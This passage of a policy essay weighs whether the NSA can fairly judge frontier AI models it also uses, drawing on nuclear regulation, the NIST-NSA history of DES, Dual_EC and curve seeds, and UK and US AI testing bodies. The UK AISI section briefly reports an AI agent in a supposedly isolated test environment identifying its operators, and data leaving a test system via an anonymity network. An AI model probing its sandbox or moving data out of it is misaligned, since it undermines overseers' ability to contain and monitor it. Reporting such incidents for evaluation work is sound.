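A statistical study like Konisky and Teodoro's would not work for AI. Konisky and Teodoro needed more than 49,000 yearly records of plants and hospitals to detect a gap of one percentage point, and CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even if the government published every verdict, there would be too few verdicts to distinguish a modest bias from chance.

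An experiment would need far fewer models. Researchers with security clearances could remove the models' names from past evaluation files and give the same files to reviewers from the NSA and from a body that has no use for the models. Some reviewers would read that the proposed user was a government agency, and others that it was a hospital or bank with identical security. If NSA reviewers approved the government agency more often than the hospital or bank, and the other reviewers did not, that would be evidence of leniency.

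The researchers could test for excess restriction by varying whether the file described the government as the only current holder of the model. That has little to do with how dangerous a hospital's access would be, so if NSA reviewers refused the hospital more often when the government was the only holder, they would be protecting the government's advantage.

NSA reviewers might also disagree with the others because they know more. Former NSA staff could help separate expertise from bias, since they have similar training but no longer need the models for their work. If they sided with their old colleagues, expertise would be the more likely explanation, although some former staff may stay loyal to the agency. Reviewers might also be more careful in an exercise than under a real deadline, so the experiment could understate the bias.

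Real decisions would still be worth recording, especially the date of each verdict, the reasons for it, any change to the threshold, and the date each agency began using the model in its own work. Investigators could then check whether officials moved the threshold just as an attractive model approached it, or kept a review open after the testers had finished.

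## What nuclear regulation shows about separating judge from user

Nuclear power offers a long record of governments judging the safety of a technology they also want. For 20 years, one US agency made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian reactors and licensed those reactors. Congress then moved power plant licensing to a separate agency but left weapons factories and naval reactors largely under the control of their users. Since 2025, the Trump administration has been undoing some of that separation.

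### One commission with three duties

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 it opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC two more duties: encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Combining these duties gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history from the agency that later took over licensing.

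They think the AEC considered safety less urgent than growth, but not less important. Everyone could see whether companies were building reactors, but safety questions were matters of judgment, and officials found it easier to assume that scientists would eventually answer them. This is close to what the multitask model predicts for an agency when only one of its two duties is visible.

An early example came in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces more fuel than it consumes, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled designs. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis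 Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program".

The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. It offered a copy to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the committee kept it confidential. The committee's staff then considered whether to have separate agencies promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against the split, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Defenders of the NSA's role make a similar argument about AI today.

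Congress chose a middle course in 1957. It wrote the expert panel into law, made the panel's reports on licensing cases public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it wanted, which provided government insurance for reactor owners.

### The accident study that stayed unpublished

According to Time, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in property damage. The AEC published the study with many qualifications, and opponents of nuclear power quoted the numbers for years.

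Reactors were getting much larger by 1964, so the AEC had Brookhaven update the study. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that the update, finished in 1965, put the possible deaths at up to 45,000. It adds that the AEC withheld the results for eight years because it feared more opposition to new licenses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic of the industry, forced their release in 1973 with a freedom of information request.

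The AEC had a reasonable argument for caution. Both studies estimated how bad an accident could be but not how likely it was, so a figure of 45,000 deaths could frighten people about something engineers thought would almost certainly never happen. Experts had wanted to know the probability of accidents since at least 1950, but the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that early attempts to calculate it failed because operating experience and computing power were limited.

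But the AEC had published the 1957 study despite the same weakness. Secrecy also became harder to defend over time. In 1967, an AEC task force acknowledged that a melted core in a large reactor might break through the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material. Utilities were then asking to build closer to cities, so people deciding whether to accept a plant nearby had good reason to want the newer estimate.

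### The emergency cooling hearings

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless the emergency core cooling system quickly pumps in more. Once the AEC could no longer count on containment, its safety case depended heavily on this system, which nobody had tested at a realistic scale. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a national priority.

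In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict accidents.

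Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules that in effect capped how much heat a reactor could generate. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories doubted that the rules were adequate. The AEC then called public hearings, hoping to settle the issue for all plants at once.

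The hearings began in January 1972 and filled 135 days over a year and a half. Some of the most damaging testimony came from people who worked for the AEC or its laboratories. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had warned their superiors that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to base licenses on it. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory testified that he also had doubts and named colleagues who shared them. The AEC's final rule made small but important changes to the interim version.

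The AEC may have been largely right about the hardware. When the larger Idaho test reactor ran its first nuclear tests in the late 1970s, emergency cooling worked better than the computer models had predicted. But by 1971 the AEC had given outsiders good reason to distrust its judgment. Its experts had stayed objective, since they found the problem and wrote it down, but senior officials showed bias in what they funded and what they told people outside the agency.

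### The split of 1974

The AEC tried internal separation first. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved reactor safety research out of the division that was developing the breeder. By then critics were comparing the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse, and many people wanted complete separation.

Some supporters of separating nuclear licensing from research and weapons work wanted more reactors. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The two agencies it created began work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons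 work, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

Congress designed the NRC so that no single official could easily control its decisions. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* explains that only the agency's five commissioners can license a reactor. They serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards each make their own recommendations before the commissioners vote. The commissioners cannot refuse a license to a reactor that meets the stated requirements. This protects applicants from excess restriction, and the June 2026 order on frontier models has no similar rule.

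Other countries accepted the principle in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Article 8 requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy. The word "utilization" matters for AI because it extends the rule to agencies that use a technology as well as those that promote it. But the treaty covers only civilian power plants on land, so a country can comply and still let its military judge the safety of its own reactors.

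### Weapons factories that judged themselves

The 1974 act did not give the NRC authority over the factories that made nuclear weapons. The Energy Department and its predecessors ran them for nearly half a century without independent outside oversight, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. By the late 1980s, members of Congress saw that the aging plants had developed serious health and safety problems. In 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The government now expects the remaining cleanup of the Energy Department's sites to cost more than $500 billion.

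This is the clearest nuclear example of too much leniency toward a government's own use. The department needed weapons parts on schedule, secrecy kept outsiders from seeing how it made them, and workers, neighbors and later taxpayers bore much of the harm.

Congress created the safety board in 1988 to advise the Energy Secretary on protecting the public at these sites. It can investigate and recommend, but it cannot order the department to act. The U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* gives the Secretary 30 days to comment on a draft recommendation. The Secretary must then accept or reject the final version and, if accepting it, write a plan to carry it out. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the president.

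A board like this depends on access to information, and the department has sometimes resisted providing it. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting its staff's dealings with the board. HSToday reported that the Government Accountability Office found some of the restrictions had no basis in law, and that the department replaced the order in June 2020. The department and the board also disagreed about whom the board protects. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) describes a 2019 recommendation on preparing for a leak of tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River Site. The board feared that the department might reject it because most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors.

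Nine years after its creation, however, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board argued that its work had shown safety could improve without more layers of regulation, and it opposed putting the sites under an outside regulator. The board had an interest in this conclusion, since a regulator with full powers might have replaced it. But it also had staff with security clearances and years of experience inside the plants, so its opinion is evidence that advice can be useful even without the power to give orders.

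### Why the navy's reactors have stayed safe

Naval Reactors, a joint program of the Navy and the Energy Department, is the best argument for letting a user judge its own technology. It designs the Navy's reactors, sets the rules for running them, trains the operators and inspects the ships. By its own account, its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

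One reason is that the Navy has little to gain from lenient reactor rules. A ship's crew would be the first to suffer from an accident, and submarine crews live a short walk from the reactor for months at a time. An accident in port could also deprive the Navy of much of the benefit of nuclear ships, because foreign governments would stop letting them dock.

The program's leaders also have unusual independence from the officers who want ships at sea. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than three decades. Under a 1982 order by President Reagan, which Congress later wrote into law, directors serve eight-year terms. They stay long enough to answer for their own decisions, and a fleet commander cannot replace them. In practice, the program separates the captain who uses a reactor from the engineers who judge it, even though both serve the Navy. It has also sent new designs to the NRC and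 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for review, although it needs no NRC license.

Investigators of the 2003 Columbia space shuttle disaster told NASA to look to Naval Reactors as a model, partly because Naval Reactors managers ask for dissenting opinions. The AEC's leaders, by contrast, had tried to contain dissent about emergency cooling.

Other armed forces also judged their own reactors, with worse results. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including a loss of coolant on the submarine K-19 in 1961 that killed eight men within weeks. That same year, a small reactor that the US Army was developing for remote bases exploded in Idaho and killed its three operators. The US Navy's good record therefore owes more to how it ran its program than to its being both user and judge.

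The US Navy's experience supports one argument for involving users in judging safety. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had failed and that the reactor had shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to reach the surface. Rickover's naval reactor program afterwards changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. An outside judge who cared only about preventing reactor accidents might have missed the danger of shutting one down at the wrong moment.

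| | Civilian power plants | Weapons factories | Naval reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Utilities | Energy Department | Navy |
| Safety judge since the split | NRC | Energy Department, with advice from an outside board since 1988 | Naval Reactors |
| Can an outsider stop operations? | Yes, the NRC can | No, except through the president, Congress or the courts | No, except through the president or Congress |
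| Who suffers first from an accident? | Workers and neighbors | Workers and neighbors | The crew |
| Record | One major accident, with little radiation released | Widespread contamination | No reactor accident reported |

### Two accidents after separation

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel confused the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. Containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped.

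The NRC had been a separate regulator for four years and had no duty to promote nuclear power. It still missed the danger, because it shared the AEC's assumption that a serious loss of coolant would probably start with a large broken pipe. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 had focused on the same scenario. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the operators. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate also found that some of the AEC's promotional attitudes had survived at the NRC.

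This is not surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished work. Splitting an agency removes a conflicting duty immediately, but habits and blind spots take longer to change. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC tightened operator training, placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study problems at operating reactors. The AEC, by contrast, had tried to keep bad news quiet in 1971. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody could have hidden an accident that led about 144,000 people to leave their homes.

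Japan shows how little a formal separation can achieve. From 2001, its main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had its own name and staff but belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulation and promotion, so a regulator who was strict with the industry might later work for people he had antagonized.

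In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach about 15 meters at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, far higher than the plant was built to withstand. TEPCO did not build new defenses, and it gave the regulator the figure only on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that size flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that regulators had known for years that the plant could lose all its power in a tsunami but had not made TEPCO act.

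The Fukushima accident suggests that Japan had never really separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it, though some cite the accident as proof that separation fails. Japan had promised effective separation when it joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the promise was not enough to produce it. In 2012 the country created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to agencies that promote nuclear power.

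### The US changes of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently been moving the other way. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House before publishing them. On May 23, he signed four orders on nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to set 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactors. Another order sets the Energy Department a goal of having three new test reactors running by July 4, 2026. A third requires the Army to start running a reactor on a domestic base by the end of September 2028, and the Army itself would regulate it.

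The administration argues that excessive regulation has held nuclear power back for decades. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, describes what happened inside the agency over the following months:

- Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025. Hanson called his dismissal illegal.
- The NRC lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year.
- A senior legal adviser from the Energy Department joined a committee that recommends changes at the NRC.
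- In January 2026, the Energy Department dropped its rule that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing the commission's own standards.

Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, testified that the legal adviser, Seth Cohen, had told him the agency would "rubber-stamp" reactors that the energy and defense departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies do their safety reviews at the same time.

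Stein partly defends these changes, noting that presidents have always appointed commissioners and approved the NRC's budget, and that President Obama's staff quietly pressed one chairman to resign. He thinks the important protections are inside the agency, where the staff and the expert committee can each say that a reactor is unsafe. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025), three former NRC chairs argue that the White House's changes threaten the agency's record. They are defending an institution they once led, but the Japanese case supports their concern. A president who chooses commissioners influences the regulator's general direction, but having an official from the department that promotes reactors sit on a committee that reshapes the regulator is much closer to the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

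The Energy Department met its deadline. Four reactors it had authorized achieved a stable chain reaction by July 4, 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The last, Aalo-X in Idaho, did so eight months after its builders broke ground. But it ran at "zero power", producing almost no heat. Such a test reveals little about whether a reactor can be cooled safely at full power. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that experts think small reactors may still be years from supplying much electricity.

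In October, the NRC issued a final rule that lets a company seeking a commercial reactor license cite an earlier authorization by the energy or defense department as evidence that the design is safe. Executive Order 14300 calls for the NRC to review only the new risks of commercial use, not those the departments have already addressed. The rule is more careful than the order because companies must still show how the earlier approval meets the NRC's requirements and account for differences in design, site and hazards. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), the NRC will still evaluate each commercial project independently.

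The NRC has also proposed rewriting its licensing rules, in a 553-page document (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and the commission has all five members again (Geiger, 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). It is too early to know whether safety has suffered. Stephen Burns, one of the three former chairs, told Camacho that the real test would be how the NRC handles designs that the energy and defense departments have already approved. A few refusals or added conditions would show that its judgment still affects the outcome.

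White House involvement has not always sped things up, either. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under White House review in February 2026.

### What carries over to AI

The AEC's history resembles today's AI testing more closely than later nuclear regulation does. In the 1950s, reactor experts could describe a terrible accident but could not calculate its probability. Similarly, model testers may find that a model can break into a well-defended network, but they cannot say how many customers would try to use it that way. Much then depends on judgment, which an agency's other interests can influence.

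The lesson about publicity also applies to frontier models. Outsiders learned about the accident study through a freedom of information request and about the experts' doubts largely through public hearings. The US framework for frontier models provides for neither public hearings nor published reasons for decisions. If an NSA tester had doubts like Rosen and Colmar's, the public would be much less likely to hear about them. Some secrecy is unavoidable with hacking tools, whereas AEC officials could discuss most reactor safety problems openly.

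AI could also have a counterpart to the October 2026 rule, in which a civilian judge accepts the NSA's finding that a model is safe as a starting point for deciding on a wider release. That would save time, but the NSA would have tested the model for use by trained, cleared staff on protected networks. A developer would need to explain what changes when the users are anonymous customers, much as a reactor company has to explain what changes when it moves a design from a remote test site to a town.

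The navy's example is less useful to supporters of the NSA than it appears, because submariners bear the risk of their own reactor, while an agency that uses a model to attack or test networks can leave most of the harm to others. If the model damages a hospital's computers or someone steals a copy, the victims will be patients and other people outside the NSA. In this respect the agency is more like the weapons factories. The NSA could copy the navy's long terms for directors and its habit of asking for dissent more easily than its incentives.

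Reactors take years to build, which gave regulators time that AI testers do not have. The AEC could issue a construction permit, study the remaining questions while the plant was being built, and demand changes before it started operating. By 1970 the agency needed more than 18 months to process a permit. The June 2026 order allows up to 30 days for government access to a model, and a competitor may release something better within weeks. A staged release to trusted partners works something like the two-step reactor license, but only for closed models, since nobody can recall published weights.

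Nuclear regulators also had better science than AI testers do. They knew how much heat the fuel would produce after shutdown and at what temperature its metal casing would fail, so they could set numerical limits and check a design against them. Testers have no comparable theory for predicting how a frontier model will behave with new users and tools. This makes expertise more valuable in AI, which strengthens the case for the security agencies as judges. It also makes a biased verdict harder to expose, because there is no calculation that others can repeat to show it is wrong.

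The biggest difference from frontier AI is that after 1954, Washington wanted utilities to build as many reactors as possible, which pushed the AEC toward leniency. The AEC, the NRC and Japan's regulators therefore provide little evidence about an agency that might prefer to keep a technology to itself.

The years before 1954 are more relevant to that question. Under the 1946 law, the government controlled nuclear technology and kept most of the technical information secret, largely for military reasons. Companies complained that they could not develop civilian uses without that information. Congress changed the law in 1954 mostly because it feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, although reactors were still dangerous. Officials had openly given national security, not safety, as the reason for the restriction, which made it easier to argue about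 than a refusal based on a classified test. Even so, private companies waited eight years for access, and they got it because the government's own interests changed.

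## Can a civilian body judge models without the security agencies' secrets?

After 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could check a reactor design with its own engineers and published physics. A civilian body judging AI models may lack some of the facts it needs. The NSA might know, but be unable to reveal, that a foreign intelligence service is about to steal a model, or that the model can break into equipment that most hospitals use. Without this information, the civilian body could clear a dangerous model. If the NSA does share such facts, the body often cannot check them, so the agency could steer the verdict by choosing what to share.

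Encryption is the closest test case. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, sets encryption standards for civilian agencies, and companies around the world use them too. NIST has taken the NSA's advice since the 1970s. The NSA knows far more about codes than NIST does, but it also intercepts foreign communications, so it can gain from a weak standard.

### Who decides under the 1987 law

In 1984, President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting sensitive but unclassified government computers. Many members of Congress did not want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian systems, so the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the job of setting standards for those systems to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST a year later. The Commerce Secretary approves the standards, and the president can reject or change them. According to NIST, a 2002 law kept it in charge and directed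 it to consult agencies such as the NSA. NIST does not have to follow their advice.

The two agencies then weakened this independence with a 1989 memorandum, which required a joint working group to review NIST's new security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could go on to the president. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime.

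Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote that any NSA veto under this agreement would have been inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. His assessment appears in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that drew on reports from seven outside experts. A 2010 memorandum replaced the agreement. Felten considered the memorandum closer to the law, although it kept the joint review before publication.

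### DES: better tables and a shorter key

In the mid-1970s, the bureau turned an IBM algorithm called Lucifer into the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. The final version had new S-boxes, the tables that the algorithm uses to scramble data, and nobody explained the change. It also had a shorter key, the secret number that encrypts and decrypts a message. Outsiders suspected that both changes made DES easier to break.

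They were wrong about the tables. Well after DES became a standard, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that traces how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form, and the new tables resisted it. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security executive and another of the seven experts, wrote that Lucifer with its original tables, despite its longer key, would have been weaker than DES against anyone who knew the attack. The NSA may deserve only part of the credit, because the IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith later wrote that IBM's designers also knew about the attack. Either way, a civilian judge working only from published research would have had no reason to ask for the change.

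The suspicion about the key was better founded. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion (2<sup>56</sup>) possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 64-bit key in the original proposal would have given an attacker 256 times as many to try. Lucifer's key had 128 bits. Lipner noted that a shorter key made DES easier to build into the chips of the time, but Felten knew of no technical justification for the shorter key and wrote that a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. NIST has no written record of how the bureau made the decision.

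Felten suggests that the short key may be an early sign of the NSA's "mixed motives". If so, the public got weaker protection than it could have had because of a bias toward restriction, which is largely missing from the nuclear record. Something similar may have happened with NIST's Digital Signature Standard, which the NSA designed. Users wanted a way to exchange secret keys, but the standard only let them sign messages. Lipner, who worked for a technology vendor at the time, recalls speculation that the NSA wanted to slow the spread of encryption. Companies mostly ignored the standard and used RSA, a rival algorithm.

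### Dual_EC: trusting the adviser

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four ways to generate random numbers. One, Dual_EC, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which one can add points and multiply them by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working out which number someone multiplied by is practically impossible. The generator starts with a secret number, *s*. It calculates *s*Q and outputs most of the digits of the result, then calculates *s*P to get its next secret number.

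Suppose the person who chose the points made P equal to *d*Q and kept *d* secret. That person can take the output and try the roughly 65,000 ways of filling in the missing digits. The right one gives *s*Q. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P, the generator's next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on.

Researchers pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2005, while the standard was still in draft. In early 2006, two independent public studies found that the output was not properly random, as a letter to NIST on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) recounts. Dropping more digits from the output would have fixed the randomness problem and made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

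NIST could have rejected Dual_EC without classified information, because outsiders had found both problems without it. But NIST had nobody on staff at the time who specialized in elliptic curves, and it was unwilling to overrule the NSA. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and NIST did not ask for proof. NIST allowed users to generate their own points, but products seeking government validation had to include the NSA's.

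The government's role as a customer also influenced the decision. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, and the NSA wanted existing devices to qualify for validation. NIST cited the department's use as one reason not to change the design further. Officials could be similarly lenient with AI, clearing a flawed model because an agency had already built its work around it.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the Dual_EC algorithm, and it later removed it. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but Lipner saw no clear sign that the NSA or NIST had deliberately weakened the algorithm.

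Few people may have used Dual_EC, although some versions of a popular encryption library used it by default. Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer on the panel, thought the harm to NIST was greater. In Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, he called the damage to its credibility "considerable" and wrote that its other work with the NSA now needed critical review.

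### The elliptic-curve seeds: sound work that people distrusted

That other work included a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which help secure much of the web. The method for making each curve put an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The output determined the curve. The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

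The NSA could not choose a curve directly, but it could have tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers this suspicion reasonable because of what happened with Dual_EC. The best available explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician associated with them. He recalled hashing a joke sentence, perhaps one about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but could not remember the exact words, and he died in 2023.

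In October 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to find the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds, an ordinary random-number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that started at 1:52 a.m. UTC on August 16, 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own code.

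The discovery greatly limits how much the NSA could have cheated. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any second and then any of the first 16 suitable curves generated from it, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 2<sup>30</sup>. The best-known theory of how it might have rigged the curves relied on about 2<sup>70</sup> choices, a trillion times as many.

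If the secret weakness affected one curve in a million, a billion choices would still have given the NSA about a thousand weak curves to choose from. But after more than 25 years of public research, nobody has found a weakness that common. Nobody knows why about half of the valid seeds went unused, though this is a minor puzzle.

So the NSA's work on the curves appears to have been sound, but the suspicion still did harm. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote that the speculation had "harmed confidence in robust cryptographic systems". The NSA could have prevented most of this harm by publishing a short note on its method in 2000. Later, it may not have been able to dispel the suspicion, because the person who knew most had misremembered.

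The same could happen with a correct NSA verdict on an AI model. The verdict might be even harder to confirm years later, because an investigator would need a copy of the model, the test questions and the exact settings.

### What the 2014 review recommended

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when warranted. To do that, NIST would need to hire more cryptographers and involve more outside experts. Lipner proposed that whenever the NSA did a classified evaluation of a standard, NIST should also release an unclassified one with consistent results.

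The reviewers themselves partly depended on the NSA. NIST could not show the seven experts its communications with the agency until the NSA had reviewed them, and nobody from the NSA attended the panel's main meeting. NIST (2014) reported that it had removed Dual_EC and was reworking how it developed standards. It also began requiring its standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions.

Several of the experts pointed to a better example, the public competition that NIST, a civilian body, held to replace DES. Cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and attacked each other's. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the NSA later approved for protecting classified information.

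This method is harder to use for AI, because everyone can safely study an encryption design but not an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The academics who exposed Dual_EC could work from the published draft. If the NSA made a similar mistake with a classified AI test, far fewer people could notice it.

### How UK AISI is placed

Britain has responded to the dilemma by putting former intelligence staff inside a civilian testing body, UK AISI. The institute is part of the science department, and its roughly 100 employees come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its interim director in May, Adam Beaumont, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who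 signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute may also supply models to the security agencies, since the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through it. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* does not explain whether they were helping with the tests or using the model for their own work. If it was for their own work, they would have a stake in the institute's good relations with developers, who give it models voluntarily. A harsh public report could then lead developers to withdraw access from both the testers and the agencies.

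In October, the Cabinet Office, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre issued a joint press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), announcing both new model evaluations and wider government use of frontier AI for cyber defense. Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, also works with the institute to plan for incidents involving AI agents.

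Britain has been more careful about personal conflicts than institutional ones. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. GCHQ has no equivalent way to give up its interest in new models.

The AI Security Institute's publications are the best evidence that it can still judge independently. It released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that these included a simulated 32-step attack that the model completed. The institute also publishes its own failures. In one experiment, an AI agent inside a supposedly isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and who was operating it. In July, the institute's security monitoring caught data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network,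 which it has also described publicly.

But the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has withheld any findings because they were awkward for GCHQ rather than because they could help attackers. A published finding that the security agencies had opposed would be stronger evidence of its independence than any of the reports so far.

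### CAISI's classified work

CAISI is in a weaker position to disagree with the security agencies. The New York Times put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million, while the AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million (£66 million) a year. Classified testing alongside other agencies gives CAISI access to secrets and skills it could not get alone. But if it relies on borrowed experts for the hardest parts of a test, it may be unable to tell when they are wrong, as NIST was with elliptic curves.

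NIST does not say in its announcement which agencies take part, whether CAISI can overrule their evaluators, or who decides what CAISI may publish. It would also help to know whether those agencies see the results before CAISI reaches its own conclusion.

Under the roles Congress set out in 1987, NIST decides on civilian encryption and the NSA advises. The June 2026 executive order reverses those roles for covered frontier models, giving the determination to the NSA's director and only an advisory role to NIST. A stronger CAISI could form its own opinion of a model but would have no power under the order to correct the NSA.

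### What a classified benchmark hides

When a benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check whether its tasks resemble real attacks. They also cannot check whether testers gave each company's model the same tools and time, which can greatly affect the score.

Chance can affect the result too. Suppose a model counts as covered if it breaks into a test network in at least half of its attempts, and its true success rate is 45 percent. It would reach the threshold by luck about half the time in a test of 10 attempts, but less than a fifth of the time in a test of 100. A developer that knew only that its model had reached the threshold could not tell whether to ask for another test.

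Officials could also change the threshold without anyone noticing. As a partial remedy, the NSA could publish a hash of the benchmark and the threshold on the day it sets them, which would not reveal the questions. A cleared inspector could later confirm that nobody had changed them. This would not show that the threshold was sensible.

Testers have good reason to keep test questions secret, but they could often publish the scores, the number of attempts and the margin of error. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview, for example, published the model's results on a difficult hacking test without giving attackers instructions.

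### What the EU AI Act leaves unjudged

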